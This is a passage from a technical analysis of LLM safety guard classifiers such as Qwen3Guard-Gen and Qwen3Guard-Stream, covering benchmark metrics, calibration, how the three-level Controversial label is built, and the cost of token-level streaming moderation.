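WildGuard scores higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but lower on OpenAI Moderation. Aegis has the stricter policy, so flagging borderline prompts raises a guard's score there and lowers it on OpenAI Moderation. Averaging the two scores hides this difference, so an operator would do better to rely on the test set whose policy most resembles its own.

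Test sets differ in more than policy. Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard-8B further on GuardZoo but held out all of ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The model's F1 was 91.3 on new texts from the sources it had trained on, but 36.9 on the two held-out sources. All the labels followed the same 15 categories, so conflicting policies can hardly explain the drop. The texts themselves must also differ, in style, length or the kinds of harm they contain.

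The Qwen team found that policies conflict more over prompts than over responses. Its report suggests, without testing the idea, that some dataset builders may accept a borderline prompt because they trust the generator to answer it safely, while others may prefer to block the prompt before it reaches the generator. For example, a question about how lock picking works could come from a burglar or a hobbyist, and builders could label it either way depending on how far they trust the generator. Once there is a response, they can judge its content. This explanation seems plausible, but response sets also differ from one another. WildGuard-7B scores 94.7 on the XSTest responses and 64.2 on SafeRLHF.

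### What F1 hides

A guard can score an F1 of 72% with a precision of 60% and a recall of 90%, or with those two figures swapped, so F1 alone doesn't show which kind of error it makes. A guard with low precision blocks users who did nothing wrong, and one with low recall lets harmful text reach the screen. The Qwen team's plot of precision and recall shows that WildGuard flagged too much on OpenAI Moderation, which F1 alone could not show.

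As noted earlier, F1 also depends on the share of unsafe texts. Just over half of GuardZoo's texts are unsafe, a much larger share than in most products. If π is the share of unsafe texts, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a product sends a million responses, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 4.5%.

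| | Number of responses | Guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Acceptable | 999,000 | 44,955 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 45,855 |

Only 900 of the 45,855 flags are correct, so precision is about 2%. On a test set where half the responses were harmful, the same guard would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.93.

Kavumba and colleagues measured the 4.5% false positive rate for their largest StreamGuard model on the acceptable XSTest responses, which they chose as a stress test. Most people use a chat product for things like recipes and emails, and a guard should wrongly flag far fewer of those responses. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the guard in the example would raise 999 false flags, and 47% of its flags would be correct. The share of harmful responses is also an assumption, and would be higher in a product that attracts people trying to get past its safeguards.

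The formula also gives the false positive rate an operator needs. For half of all flags to be correct in this example, the guard can raise no more than 900 false flags among 999,000 acceptable responses, a rate of 0.09%. The standard test sets are too small to measure such a low rate. In a set with 1,000 acceptable texts, a guard with this rate would raise about one false flag on average, but might raise none or three by chance.

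### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

An operator that can tolerate only a limited number of false flags needs to know how much harmful text a guard catches within that limit. Researchers measure this by raising the threshold until the guard flags only, say, 1% of acceptable texts, then reporting its recall at that threshold. F1 at the default threshold can be a poor guide to this recall.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards that had almost equal F1 scores but differed widely in how many harmful texts they caught at a low false positive rate. LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters, reads the whole text at once and outputs a probability without writing anything. The other is a reasoning guard with 1.24 billion parameters, which writes out an argument before giving its verdict. GuardReasoner-1B, a published reasoning guard of that size, had an average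 F1 of 82.1, and LeanGuard had 82.9. But at a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught only 10.1%.

Na's explanation is that the reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1 because it produces its verdict after writing out reasoning that already supports one side. Suppose it gives a score of exactly 0.999 to 40 of 1,000 acceptable texts and to most of the harmful ones. An operator who allows only ten false flags must set the threshold above 0.999, and the guard then misses nearly all the harmful texts. Rescaling the scores can't help, because texts with the same score would still be tied and no threshold could separate them.

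Written reasoning didn't seem to improve the verdicts. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model both ways, and its F1 score was 81.35 with written reasoning and 81.42 without. When the reasoning guard redid its reasoning from scratch several times, taking the majority verdict changed the result on only 5.08% of inputs.

That experiment changes only the reasoning, but in the comparison at 1%, LeanGuard and the reasoning guard also differ in architecture and pretraining, either of which could affect how finely a guard ranks texts. The comparison shows that a reasoning guard can have a good F1 and still be a poor choice under a strict limit, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning is the cause. LeanGuard also misses more than half of the harmful texts at that setting.

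### Calibration

A guard is calibrated if its scores match the share of texts that are unsafe, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. Calibration is separate from ranking. Squaring every score of a calibrated guard keeps the texts in the same order, so recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't change, but texts that scored 0.8 now score 0.64 even though 80% of them are still unsafe. With enough labelled examples, an operator can usually fix bad calibration by rescaling the scores, but fixing bad ranking requires a better guard.

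Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on rules from fields such as finance and education. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard.) They did not report the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because they saw no clear evidence that the token probabilities of guards such as Llama Guard are calibrated. But that area depends only on how a guard ranks the examples, so poor calibration is not a reason to omit it. Their stronger reason was that several commercial services give no scores.

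Calibration on a test set also doesn't carry over to a product with a different share of harmful text. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a set that is half unsafe. A score of 0.8 is then four times as common among unsafe texts as among acceptable ones. In a product where one response in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that a response with this score is harmful is only 4 / (4 + 999), or about 0.4%, so an operator who shows reviewers the raw score as a "probability of harm" will mislead them badly. This calculation optimistically assumes that the product's texts otherwise resemble those in the test.

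### Scoring harm categories

A test of harm categories needs its own measures, partly because a text can belong to several categories, as more than a third of the unsafe texts in GuardZoo do. Kumar and colleagues report exact match, which gives credit only for the complete correct list, and Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of categories that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the correct answer is violence and hate and the guard names only violence, exact match gives 0 and Jaccard gives 0.5. On PolyGuard's responses, Llama Guard 3 scored slightly higher than the main PolyGuard model on exact match (87.2% against 86.7%) but slightly lower on Jaccard, because it usually named a single category.

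Mo and colleagues instead use two versions of F1. Micro F1 pools the counts from all categories, so common harms affect it most. Macro F1 is the plain average of the category scores, so child abuse, with 70 of the 10,647 single-category texts, counts as much as hate speech, with 2,259. Macro F1 is more useful to an operator who cares most about a rare harm, though the score for that category alone is better still. The Qwen team published scores for each of its own categories, measured on human-labelled texts, and found Qwen3Guard accurate on most of them but weak on copyright.

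### Three levels, two labels

The standard test sets in these comparisons label each text either safe or unsafe, so researchers must decide how to count a three-level guard's middle level before they can score it. The Qwen team reports one F1 for strict mode, which counts Controversial as unsafe, and another for loose mode, which counts it as safe. Neither score measures whether Qwen3Guard puts the right texts in the middle level. If operators would disagree about a text and the guard correctly labels it Controversial, that label still counts as a miss in loose mode when the text is labeled unsafe in the test set, or as a false alarm in strict mode when it is labeled safe.

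A direct test of the Controversial label would have people from several kinds of product judge the same texts under their own policies, and would count Controversial as the correct label wherever they disagreed. Some existing datasets have finer labels, but those labels measure something else. The Needs Caution label in the Aegis datasets partly records annotators' uncertainty. SafeRLHF's severity levels and the five bands in FlexGuard's test set grade how bad a harm is. *DT-Guard* (2026) labels 5.51% of its texts Borderline, but language models produced the labels, and the developers use them for training.

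*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) uses a similar scheme, in which three specialists labelled the written reasoning of models that handle images and text as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The middle level covers reasoning that shows an intention to help with harm but gives no concrete steps, as well as harmless advice that someone could misuse. On a sample of the hardest cases, where the three had initially chosen three different labels, their agreement was a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. (Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) They had trained together and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed, so untrained annotators would probably do worse. The middle level in *GuardTrace-VL* depends on how complete the help is, whereas Qwen's depends on whether a response would count as safe in some applications and unsafe in others.

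People find the boundaries between levels hard to apply even when the overall order is clear. Annotators for *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images, requests and responses with five safety levels, compared pairs of items and judged which was riskier. When the dataset gave both items the same level, annotators judged the risks equal only 67.6% of the time, and most of the remaining ambiguity was between neighbouring levels. Qwen3Guard's middle level, Controversial, has a neighbour on each side, so human labels in a test of that level would probably be noisiest for the texts the test was meant to check.

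## How the Controversial label is produced and what it adds

A guard can learn a middle level from texts that people mark as borderline or from texts that models disagree about. ShieldLM, a 2024 guard from Tsinghua University, learned it from people's labels. More than a year later, the Qwen team relied mainly on disagreement between models, which is much cheaper but makes it harder to know what the label means.

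### Annotators who write two rules

*ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) collected 14,387 responses in Chinese and English to requests designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators marked each response safe, unsafe or controversial. For each controversial response, they also had to write a strict rule that would make it unsafe and a loose rule that would make it safe. In one of the paper's examples, a user voices a biased opinion and the model changes the subject without correcting it. A strict rule could require the model to challenge the bias, while a loose rule could accept any answer that doesn't endorse it.

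ShieldLM takes the rules as input together with the conversation. It learned to answer "unsafe" under the strict rule and "safe" under the loose one. About half of the training examples include added irrelevant rules, because operators usually have a list of rules, most of which are irrelevant to any given response. On the ShieldLM test set, the model followed loose rules 88.6% of the time and strict rules 93.4% of the time. GPT-4 followed loose rules 87.1% of the time but strict rules only 50.0% of the time.

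The choice of rules can change the labels of many responses. Zhang and colleagues had another model, ChatGLM3-6B, answer 420 provocative requests. Human judges found 90.2% of the answers safe under a loose set of rules and 74.3% safe under a strict set, so at least 15.9% of the answers were labeled differently under the two sets. The share would presumably be much lower in ordinary traffic.

### Disagreement between a strict and a loose model

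Qwen3Guard-Gen's training set has more than 1.19 million samples, over 80 times as many as ShieldLM's. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, about 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English. The Qwen team had language models write prompts for every harm category and paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. To get unsafe responses, the team used base models, which have had no training as assistants and refuse less often.

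Several Qwen models then voted on the severity level of each unlabelled text. Their combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a small set that people had labelled. But few texts came out as Controversial, in either the human-labelled or the synthetic data, so the team built that label in a separate step:

1. Divide the training data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one model is stricter than the other.
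3. Have both models label half B. Where they agree, the text gets their label. Where they disagree, it becomes Controversial.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Labelling the half that a model hasn't seen matters because a model can memorise its training labels, mistakes included.

The report contradicts itself about which training mix makes a model strict. In an experiment it describes, doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive. A few lines later, it calls the model with extra safe examples strict and says it "tends to predict Unsafe". The experimental result is more plausible, since training on more safe examples should make a model predict Safe more often, and the later passage has probably swapped the two names. The mistake doesn't change which texts become Controversial, because that label depends on the two models disagreeing, whichever one is called strict. Anyone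 reproducing the method should still check which mix produces the strict model.

To a first approximation, this procedure labels a text Controversial when it is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under ideal conditions, doubling the safe examples in the training data halves the odds that a model assigns to "unsafe". Suppose a model trained on a balanced mix gives a text a 60% chance of being unsafe, which is odds of 1.5. With twice as many safe examples, the odds fall to 0.75 and the probability to 43%, so the label changes to Safe. A text at 95% falls only to about 90% and stays Unsafe. If the strict model had twice as many unsafe examples and the loose model twice as many safe ones, they would disagree on exactly those texts that the balanced model scored between one third and two thirds. The report doesn't give the final ratios, and real models also differ by chance.

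### Distillation

The team then cleaned the labels by distillation, in which a larger model's judgements help to train or correct a smaller one. It again split the data in half and used models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

Distillation probably removed some bad labels, but it raised Qwen3Guard's scores only slightly. For the 4B model, the average F1 on English prompts rose by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode. On responses it rose by 0.50 and 0.76. The strict-mode gain on prompts came entirely from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six sets cancelled out.

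### What the label changes

To measure the Controversial label's effect, the Qwen team also trained the 4B model without it. The table gives F1 before distillation for that model and for the three-level model in both modes. The averages are calculated from the report's figures and include a few datasets that the table leaves out. "Think" is Qwen's own human-labelled set of answers and written reasoning from reasoning models.

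| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts) | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardTest (prompts) | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average of seven prompt sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
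| BeaverTails (responses) | 86.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| XSTest (responses) | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Think (responses) | 77.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Average of seven response sets | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

The label helps a lot on prompts if the operator picks the right mode. Loose mode gains about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which have permissive policies, but loses almost 11 on Aegis, which has a stricter one. Strict mode gains nearly five points on Aegis. An operator who had to use one mode for all seven prompt sets would do slightly better without the label.

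The changes are small on most response sets. Strict mode raises the average by one point, mostly because of the Think set. Moderation during streaming deals with responses, so these results suggest the third level matters less there than for prompts.

### The average of 90.0

Qwen3Guard's best-known result is the 8B model's average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts, three points ahead of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The Qwen team calculated this average by taking the better of the two modes for each test set after seeing the scores. The team explains this in a note under the table, but the report's opening chart shows the average without the explanation.

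The next table compares these figures with averages for a single fixed mode. The fixed-mode averages are arithmetic from the report's tables.

| Test sets | Better mode for each set | Always strict | Always loose | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |
| English responses | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 (WildGuard-7B) |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 68.4 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |
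| Chinese responses | 87.1 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 63.0 (NemoGuard-8B) |
| RTP-LX prompts, 40 languages | 85.0 | 85.0 | 48.8 | 80.9 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |
| PolyGuard responses, 17 languages | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 74.0 (PolyGuard-Qwen-7B) |

Qwen3Guard doesn't beat PolyGuard-Qwen on English prompts in either mode. It leads in the other five rows, even using only strict mode. Some of those leads depend on Qwen's own test sets. The Chinese averages include a set on politically sensitive topics, where PolyGuard-Qwen scores 48.3 on prompts and Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode. Without that set, PolyGuard-Qwen averages 78.5 on Chinese prompts, between Qwen3Guard's 78.0 in strict mode and 81.8 in loose mode. On English responses, the strict-mode lead over WildGuard falls from 3.7 points to 2.2 without the Think set.

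Ding and colleagues tested the 8B model independently and got a similar result on English. On their five prompt sets, it averaged 79.7 in strict mode and 84.0 in loose mode, while BingoGuard averaged 84.4. On six response sets, both Qwen3Guard modes were slightly ahead of BingoGuard.

Choosing the mode by test set may favor this guard in the comparison, because the other guards got only one setting each. PolyGuard-Qwen's average might also have risen if the researchers had picked its best threshold on each test set. The argument for choosing the mode this way is that an operator with a permissive policy would choose loose mode, so the average of 90.0 estimates how well the guard works for operators who choose correctly. Differences of ten points or more between modes are also too large to be luck.

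### A threshold instead of a label

A guard with two labels and a movable threshold might do everything that the strict and loose modes do. In the calculation above, thresholds of one third and two thirds would reproduce the strict and loose models exactly under ideal conditions. In the ablation, the model without the Controversial label scores between the two modes on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis, as a guard with its threshold in the middle would. But the Qwen team tested that model at only one setting.

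In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) rejected the Controversial label, which they say increases the cost of human review, and used an adjustable threshold instead. Their guard answers safe or unsafe, and administrators set how confident it must be before it blocks something. It averages 87.1 over six English prompt sets, compared with 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode and 84.3 in loose mode. Choosing the better mode for each set would raise Qwen3Guard-8B's average to 88.3 (calculated from their table). The table has only one OpenGuardrails score per set, so it doesn't show how much adjusting the threshold helps.

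Wang and Li also claim that Qwen3Guard can't have a threshold because it writes its verdict as text. That is wrong, since the model computes a probability for each word it might write. Ding and colleagues used those probabilities to tune a threshold for Qwen3Guard-8B at each level of enforcement in their five-band benchmark. They also published scores for Qwen3Guard's ordinary modes, so the two approaches can be compared directly by F1:

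| | Strict enforcement | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Prompts, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Prompts, tuned threshold | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Responses, strict mode | 69.0 | 79.4 | 77.5 |
| Responses, loose mode | 70.6 | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| Responses, tuned threshold | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |

On prompts, the threshold does about as well as the better mode at the two outer levels and nearly four points better at the middle level, where neither mode fits the policy. On responses, loose mode beats the threshold at all three levels without any tuning.

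This comparison puts the threshold at a slight disadvantage. The score that Ding and colleagues used compares only the probabilities of Safe and Unsafe and ignores Controversial. A text that is 96% Controversial, 2% Safe and 2% Unsafe scores 0.5, the same as a text that is 50% Safe and 50% Unsafe. A threshold on the combined probability of Controversial and Unsafe would use more of what the guard has learned. The guard had also been trained with the Controversial label, so the test doesn't show how a guard trained without it would perform.

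Ding and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model on only safe and unsafe labels and tuned its threshold in the same way. It averaged 64.3 on prompts and 64.6 on responses, compared with 75.1 and 76.6 for the tuned Qwen3Guard. But they trained it on two public datasets that are much smaller than Qwen's, so the gap can't be attributed to the Controversial label.

The choice of threshold can greatly affect the measured performance of two-label guards. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. If the same holds on Qwen's test sets, the report's tables understate these guards' performance.

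Thresholds are of little use for reasoning guards like the one Na tested because their scores cluster near zero and one. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of another reasoning guard's scores were at one of those extremes. A middle label could still give the operator a choice if the guard had learned to use it.

Tuning a threshold to maximize F1 can also go wrong. In Ding and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3's tuned F1 under strict enforcement was 66.67 on both prompts and responses. Half of those texts counted as unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would get the same score. The tuned threshold probably flagged everything or nearly everything, which would make it unusable in practice.

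The Qwen team could run the missing experiment with little extra work, since it already has the 4B model without the label. It could apply two fixed thresholds to that model and compare the results with strict and loose mode on the same test sets. If the scores matched, the label's only advantage would be saving operators the work of finding a threshold.

### Models that disagree and people who disagree

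The Qwen team intends the Controversial label for texts that different applications would treat differently, but it assigned the label to texts on which two models disagreed. Both models learned from the same labels and differed only in their mix of training examples. If those labels mark an ethnic joke as harmless, both models will probably classify it as Safe, even if readers in another country would be outraged. The models could also disagree about a message in an unfamiliar dialect, even though everyone who speaks the dialect would agree about it.

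People disagree about safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States, from different age and ethnic groups, rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. In 34% of the conversations, most raters disagreed with the label from Google's own safety experts.

In most of these disagreements, the experts called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. This happened in 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Careless errors by individuals should mostly cancel out in a majority vote of 104 raters, so the experts seem to have applied a stricter standard. A Controversial label should capture this kind of difference. The 34% disagreement rate isn't typical of ordinary chats, because people had deliberately provoked the chatbot and the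 researchers had selected a balanced mix of safe and unsafe conversations.

It is harder to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake when looking at a single text, and Aroyo and colleagues say that separating them needs more work. Zhang and colleagues looked at 50 responses on which GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed and judged 42% of them controversial. In the other 58%, one side was presumably wrong. The sample is small, and comparing GPT-4 with people is different from comparing one Qwen model with another, but the result suggests that a label based on disagreement will pick up many errors along with the texts whose classification really depends on policy.

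*SafeAtlas-VL* provides better evidence that disagreement between guards is related to risk. It based its five levels for requests and responses on the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL. Qwen3Guard has three labels and the others have two each, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers grouped these into five levels, partly by how often each combination was unsafe in existing datasets. When people compared items from neighbouring levels, they judged the higher-level item riskier 61.8% of the time and the lower-level item riskier 15.8% of the time, and called the rest ties. For items at least two levels apart, the figures were 80.2% and 5.8%.

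Different developers trained those three guards on different data, so their disagreements should reflect policy more than disagreements between two Qwen models trained on the same half of a dataset. The annotators also judged which item was riskier, which doesn't show whether people would disagree about an item, since everyone can agree that a text is moderately risky.

Qwen's own results give the label some support. Aegis and OpenAI Moderation come from different groups with different policies, and changing how the guard counts Controversial prompts moves its scores in the right direction on both. The middle level must therefore contain many prompts that one policy would forbid and the other would allow. These prompts reflect a disagreement among people, although a movable threshold might find them too.

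The evidence for responses is weaker. In the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had a higher F1 in loose mode than in strict mode even under strict enforcement, where anything above benign counts as unsafe. Flagging extra texts lowers F1 only if the share of them that is truly unsafe is less than half the existing F1. Loose mode had an F1 of 0.706, so the annotators must have rated fewer than about 35% of the responses that Qwen3Guard called Controversial as above benign. The label worked much better on prompts. Flagging Controversial prompts raised F1 by nearly 25 points under strict enforcement and lowered it by 12 under loose enforcement, which is consistent with most of them being mildly or moderately harmful.

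Running Qwen3Guard on the DICES conversations would test more directly whether the label follows human disagreement. If it does, Qwen3Guard should use the label most often on the conversations where the 104 raters were most evenly split.

The size of the middle level also seems to depend on the language. On the toxic-language set RTP-LX, the 8B model's F1 falls from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode for English prompts, and from 88.9 to 77.4 for Spanish. The drop is larger for Japanese (91.3 to 53.9) and Arabic (88.4 to 43.5). The test texts and ideas of what is offensive may differ between languages. Lack of data is not an obvious explanation, since the training set contains more Arabic prompts than Spanish ones. An operator who tests loose mode in English and then launches the product in Arabic could let through far more abuse than the English test suggested.

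## A token-level classification head on a separate guard model

Qwen3Guard-Stream uses the same three severity levels as Qwen3Guard-Gen, but it assigns one to every token of a response as the generator produces it. It is a separate language model with two classification heads on its last layer, one for prompts and one for responses. Each head is a small trained layer that turns the hidden state at a token into label probabilities.

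When a user sends a message, the product passes it to the generator and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the whole prompt, and the operator's software decides whether to stop the conversation. If the conversation continues, the software forwards each new response token to the guard, which returns a severity level and a harm category. For the 400-token burglary answer, the guard should return Safe for the first 59 tokens and Unsafe from token 60 on. The operator then needs a rule for when to act. In its tests, the Qwen team required two flagged tokens in a row.

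### Two heads on one model

Both heads start from the hidden state h of the current token. In the formulas, which follow the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, each W is a matrix of trained weights, q stands for the user's prompt (the "query"), and r stands for the response.

| Step | Prompt head | Response head |
|---|---|---|
| Project and normalise | x_q = LayerNorm(W_q-pre h) | x_r = LayerNorm(W_r-pre h) |
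| Severity probabilities | y_q-risk = softmax(W_q-risk x_q) | y_r-risk = softmax(W_r-risk x_r) |
| Category probabilities | y_q-cat = softmax(W_q-cat x_q) | y_r-cat = softmax(W_r-cat x_r) |

The first step lets each head extract the parts of the hidden state relevant to its task. Layer normalisation then rescales the result to a standard range. The last two steps produce three severity probabilities and a probability for each category.

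The bottom right formula differs from the one printed in the report, which gives the response category as softmax(W_q-cat x_q), repeating the prompt's formula. This is almost certainly a misprint, since it would give each response token a category from the prompt head and leave W_r-cat unused, even though the report lists W_r-cat among the trained weights. The sample code on Qwen's model card also uses nine category values for a prompt and eight for a response, because only prompts can be jailbreaks.

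The heads add very little to the model's size. The 4B model's hidden state has 2,560 numbers. If the projection keeps that width, the two heads together have about 13 million weights, or 0.3% of the model.

Separate heads make sense because the labels mean slightly different things for prompts and responses. The Qwen team's instructions for Qwen3Guard-Gen define a Controversial prompt as one that someone could misuse or that could lead to unsafe content, and a Controversial response as one that could become risky or offensive depending on the context or audience.

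Other token-level guards have simpler heads. StreamGuard applies a linear layer and a sigmoid to the hidden state, which gives one number for the risk of the likely continuations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard built at Astroware AI that outputs only the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It doesn't score the prompt, because the company's earlier guard, HaloGuard 1.0, does that. With either guard, an operator who wants to treat self-harm differently from copyright would need a second classifier, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream gives the category in the same step.

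### The losses

The Qwen team trained the prompt head only at the last token of the prompt, a marker that ends the user's turn. The loss there is the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for severity and one for category:

L_q = L_q-risk + L_q-cat

Training on a prompt's earlier tokens would make little sense, because the guard always receives the complete prompt. A prompt that starts with "How do I kill" could end with "a Python process" or "my neighbour", and the guard can classify it after processing the ending.

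A response needs a label at every token, so the response loss is an average over all T tokens:

L_r = (1/T) Σ (L_r-risk + L_r-cat)

In both losses, the category part applies only where the correct level is Controversial or Unsafe. In the burglary answer, all 400 tokens contribute a severity loss, but only the last 341, from token 60 onwards, contribute a category loss.

Safe tokens therefore don't train the category output. It also has no "none" option, so it assigns one of the eight harms to every token, even harmless ones. Software has to check the severity level first and ignore the category if the level is Safe, as Qwen's sample code does.

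Averaging the loss over tokens also weakens the training signal about timing in longer responses. If the guard reacts ten tokens late and gives Unsafe a probability of only 0.1 on each of those tokens, the loss is 2.3 per token, or 23 in total. This raises the average loss by 0.06 in a 400-token response and by 0.23 in a 100-token response, although the user sees the same amount of harmful text in both. Lenin and colleagues gave extra weight to tokens near the point where the harm begins, which should strengthen the signal about timing.

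The guard learned to mark where harm begins but not where it ends, because the Qwen team found the first harmful token in each training response and gave every later token the same label. If the burglary answer ended with a polite paragraph about home insurance, the guard would probably still label that paragraph Unsafe. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a function that joins neighbouring flagged tokens into highlighted passages, many of which will probably run to the end of the response.

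### Why each step is cheap

At every layer, a language model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, it compares each new token with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to set how much of each value to mix in. Later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so the keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and the software can store them.

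Qwen's code keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in an object called the stream state. The guard creates it while processing the prompt, and the software passes it back with every new token. At token 400, the guard runs only that token through its layers and looks up the earlier keys and values. Without the stream state, it would have to process the prompt and all 400 response tokens. Each new token still has to be compared with more keys as the response gets longer, but this is a small part of the work at ordinary lengths. The Qwen team found that the guard's total processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response.

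### Re-running a full guard instead

An operator could get something similar from Qwen3Guard-Gen by running it again every few tokens. The Qwen team tested this by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. A response of 1,024 tokens takes 32 runs. The first run covers 32 tokens, the second 64, and the last all 1,024:

32 + 64 + 96 + … + 1,024 = 16,896

Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each of the 1,024 response tokens once, so the repeated runs of Qwen3Guard-Gen process 16.5 times as many. The ratio rises with response length, reaching 32.5 at 2,048 tokens, where the repeated runs process 66,560 tokens. They also produce only one verdict per 32 tokens, and for each verdict Qwen3Guard-Gen has to process its instructions and write three lines of text.

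This comparison overstates how much computation the older method needs. Software for running language models can often use prefix caching, which stores the keys and values for a beginning that several requests share. Each run of Qwen3Guard-Gen would then process only the 32 new response tokens, and the total would fall to 1,024, the same as for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

Some of the gap would remain with prefix caching. Qwen3Guard-Gen's template puts the output-format instructions after the conversation, and their hidden states depend on everything before them, so the guard has to process them again in every run. If they take up about 100 tokens, the 32 runs process 32 × (32 + 100) = 4,224 tokens, roughly four times as many as Qwen3Guard-Stream. The guard also has to write out each verdict. The Qwen team measured a large advantage for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but the published comparison doesn't include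 a version of Qwen3Guard-Gen with prefix caching.

### Fewer tokens and less time

Processing fewer tokens doesn't always save time, because a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many tokens at once. *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B*, the page for a compressed copy of the guard published by Istanbul's water authority (İSKİ), compares two ways of classifying 1,000 finished responses. Feeding the tokens in one at a time took 6,224 seconds, while processing each response in a single pass took 78 seconds and gave the same labels.

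The single pass was about 80 times faster, although both methods process every token once. That would happen if responses averaged 80 tokens and a step for one token took as long as a pass over a whole response. The GPU must load all the guard's weights for each step, whether the step covers one token or 80. On those assumptions, a step took 78 milliseconds, which is too slow to keep up with a generator that writes 50 tokens a second. İSKİ advises using the token-by-token method only when the operator needs to interrupt a response.

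For the same reason, running a complete guard repeatedly can be fast enough for short answers. *SentGuard* calls its guard after each chunk of about ten tokens, and each call takes 36 milliseconds on average.

One way to speed up a token-level guard is to send it several tokens in each step. Another of Qwen's code samples sends eight at a time, and the guard returns a separate verdict for each. The first token in a chunk waits for the other seven, which takes 0.14 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

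The other way is to process many users' responses in the same step. Lenin and colleagues report that their 0.8B guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when it handles 64 responses at once on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU. A step for all 64 therefore takes about 24 milliseconds, and the guard can process about 42 tokens a second from each response. This helps a busy service, but not a company that serves one user at a time.

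A separate guard also takes up GPU memory. İSKİ measured 8.05 GB for the weights of the 4B model. Its compressed copy, which stores most weights in four bits instead of 16, needs 2.67 GB, so that the guard can share a GPU with the generator. On 200 test responses, compression made no measurable difference to accuracy. But another common four-bit format changed the label of one Turkish jailbreak prompt from Unsafe to Controversial, and loose mode would have let that prompt through. İSKİ's set had only 24 items, too few to prove that the format is worse, but the changed label is a reason for operators to test a compressed guard in their own languages.

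### A guard with its own tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Language models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so the same number can stand for different pieces of text. Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token numbers from Qwen3's tokenizer as input. If an operator's generator uses another tokenizer, the operator must convert its output to text and then split that text again with Qwen3's tokenizer. If the operator forwards the original numbers instead, the guard will process nonsense and may still return plausible labels.

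Complete text is easy to convert, but a stream can stop in the middle of a word. Suppose the generator sends "over" and then "dose", while the guard's tokenizer treats "overdose" as a single token. If the software forwards "over" immediately, the guard's stored state contains a different token than it would for the whole word. The software can wait until each word is complete, which delays the check slightly, or forward the pieces and accept splits that may have been rare in the guard's training data. An emoji or a rare Chinese character can also take several tokens, and the first may not correspond to any text. Kavumba and colleagues encountered this problem when comparing guards with different tokenizers, and they skipped every prefix that ended partway through a character.

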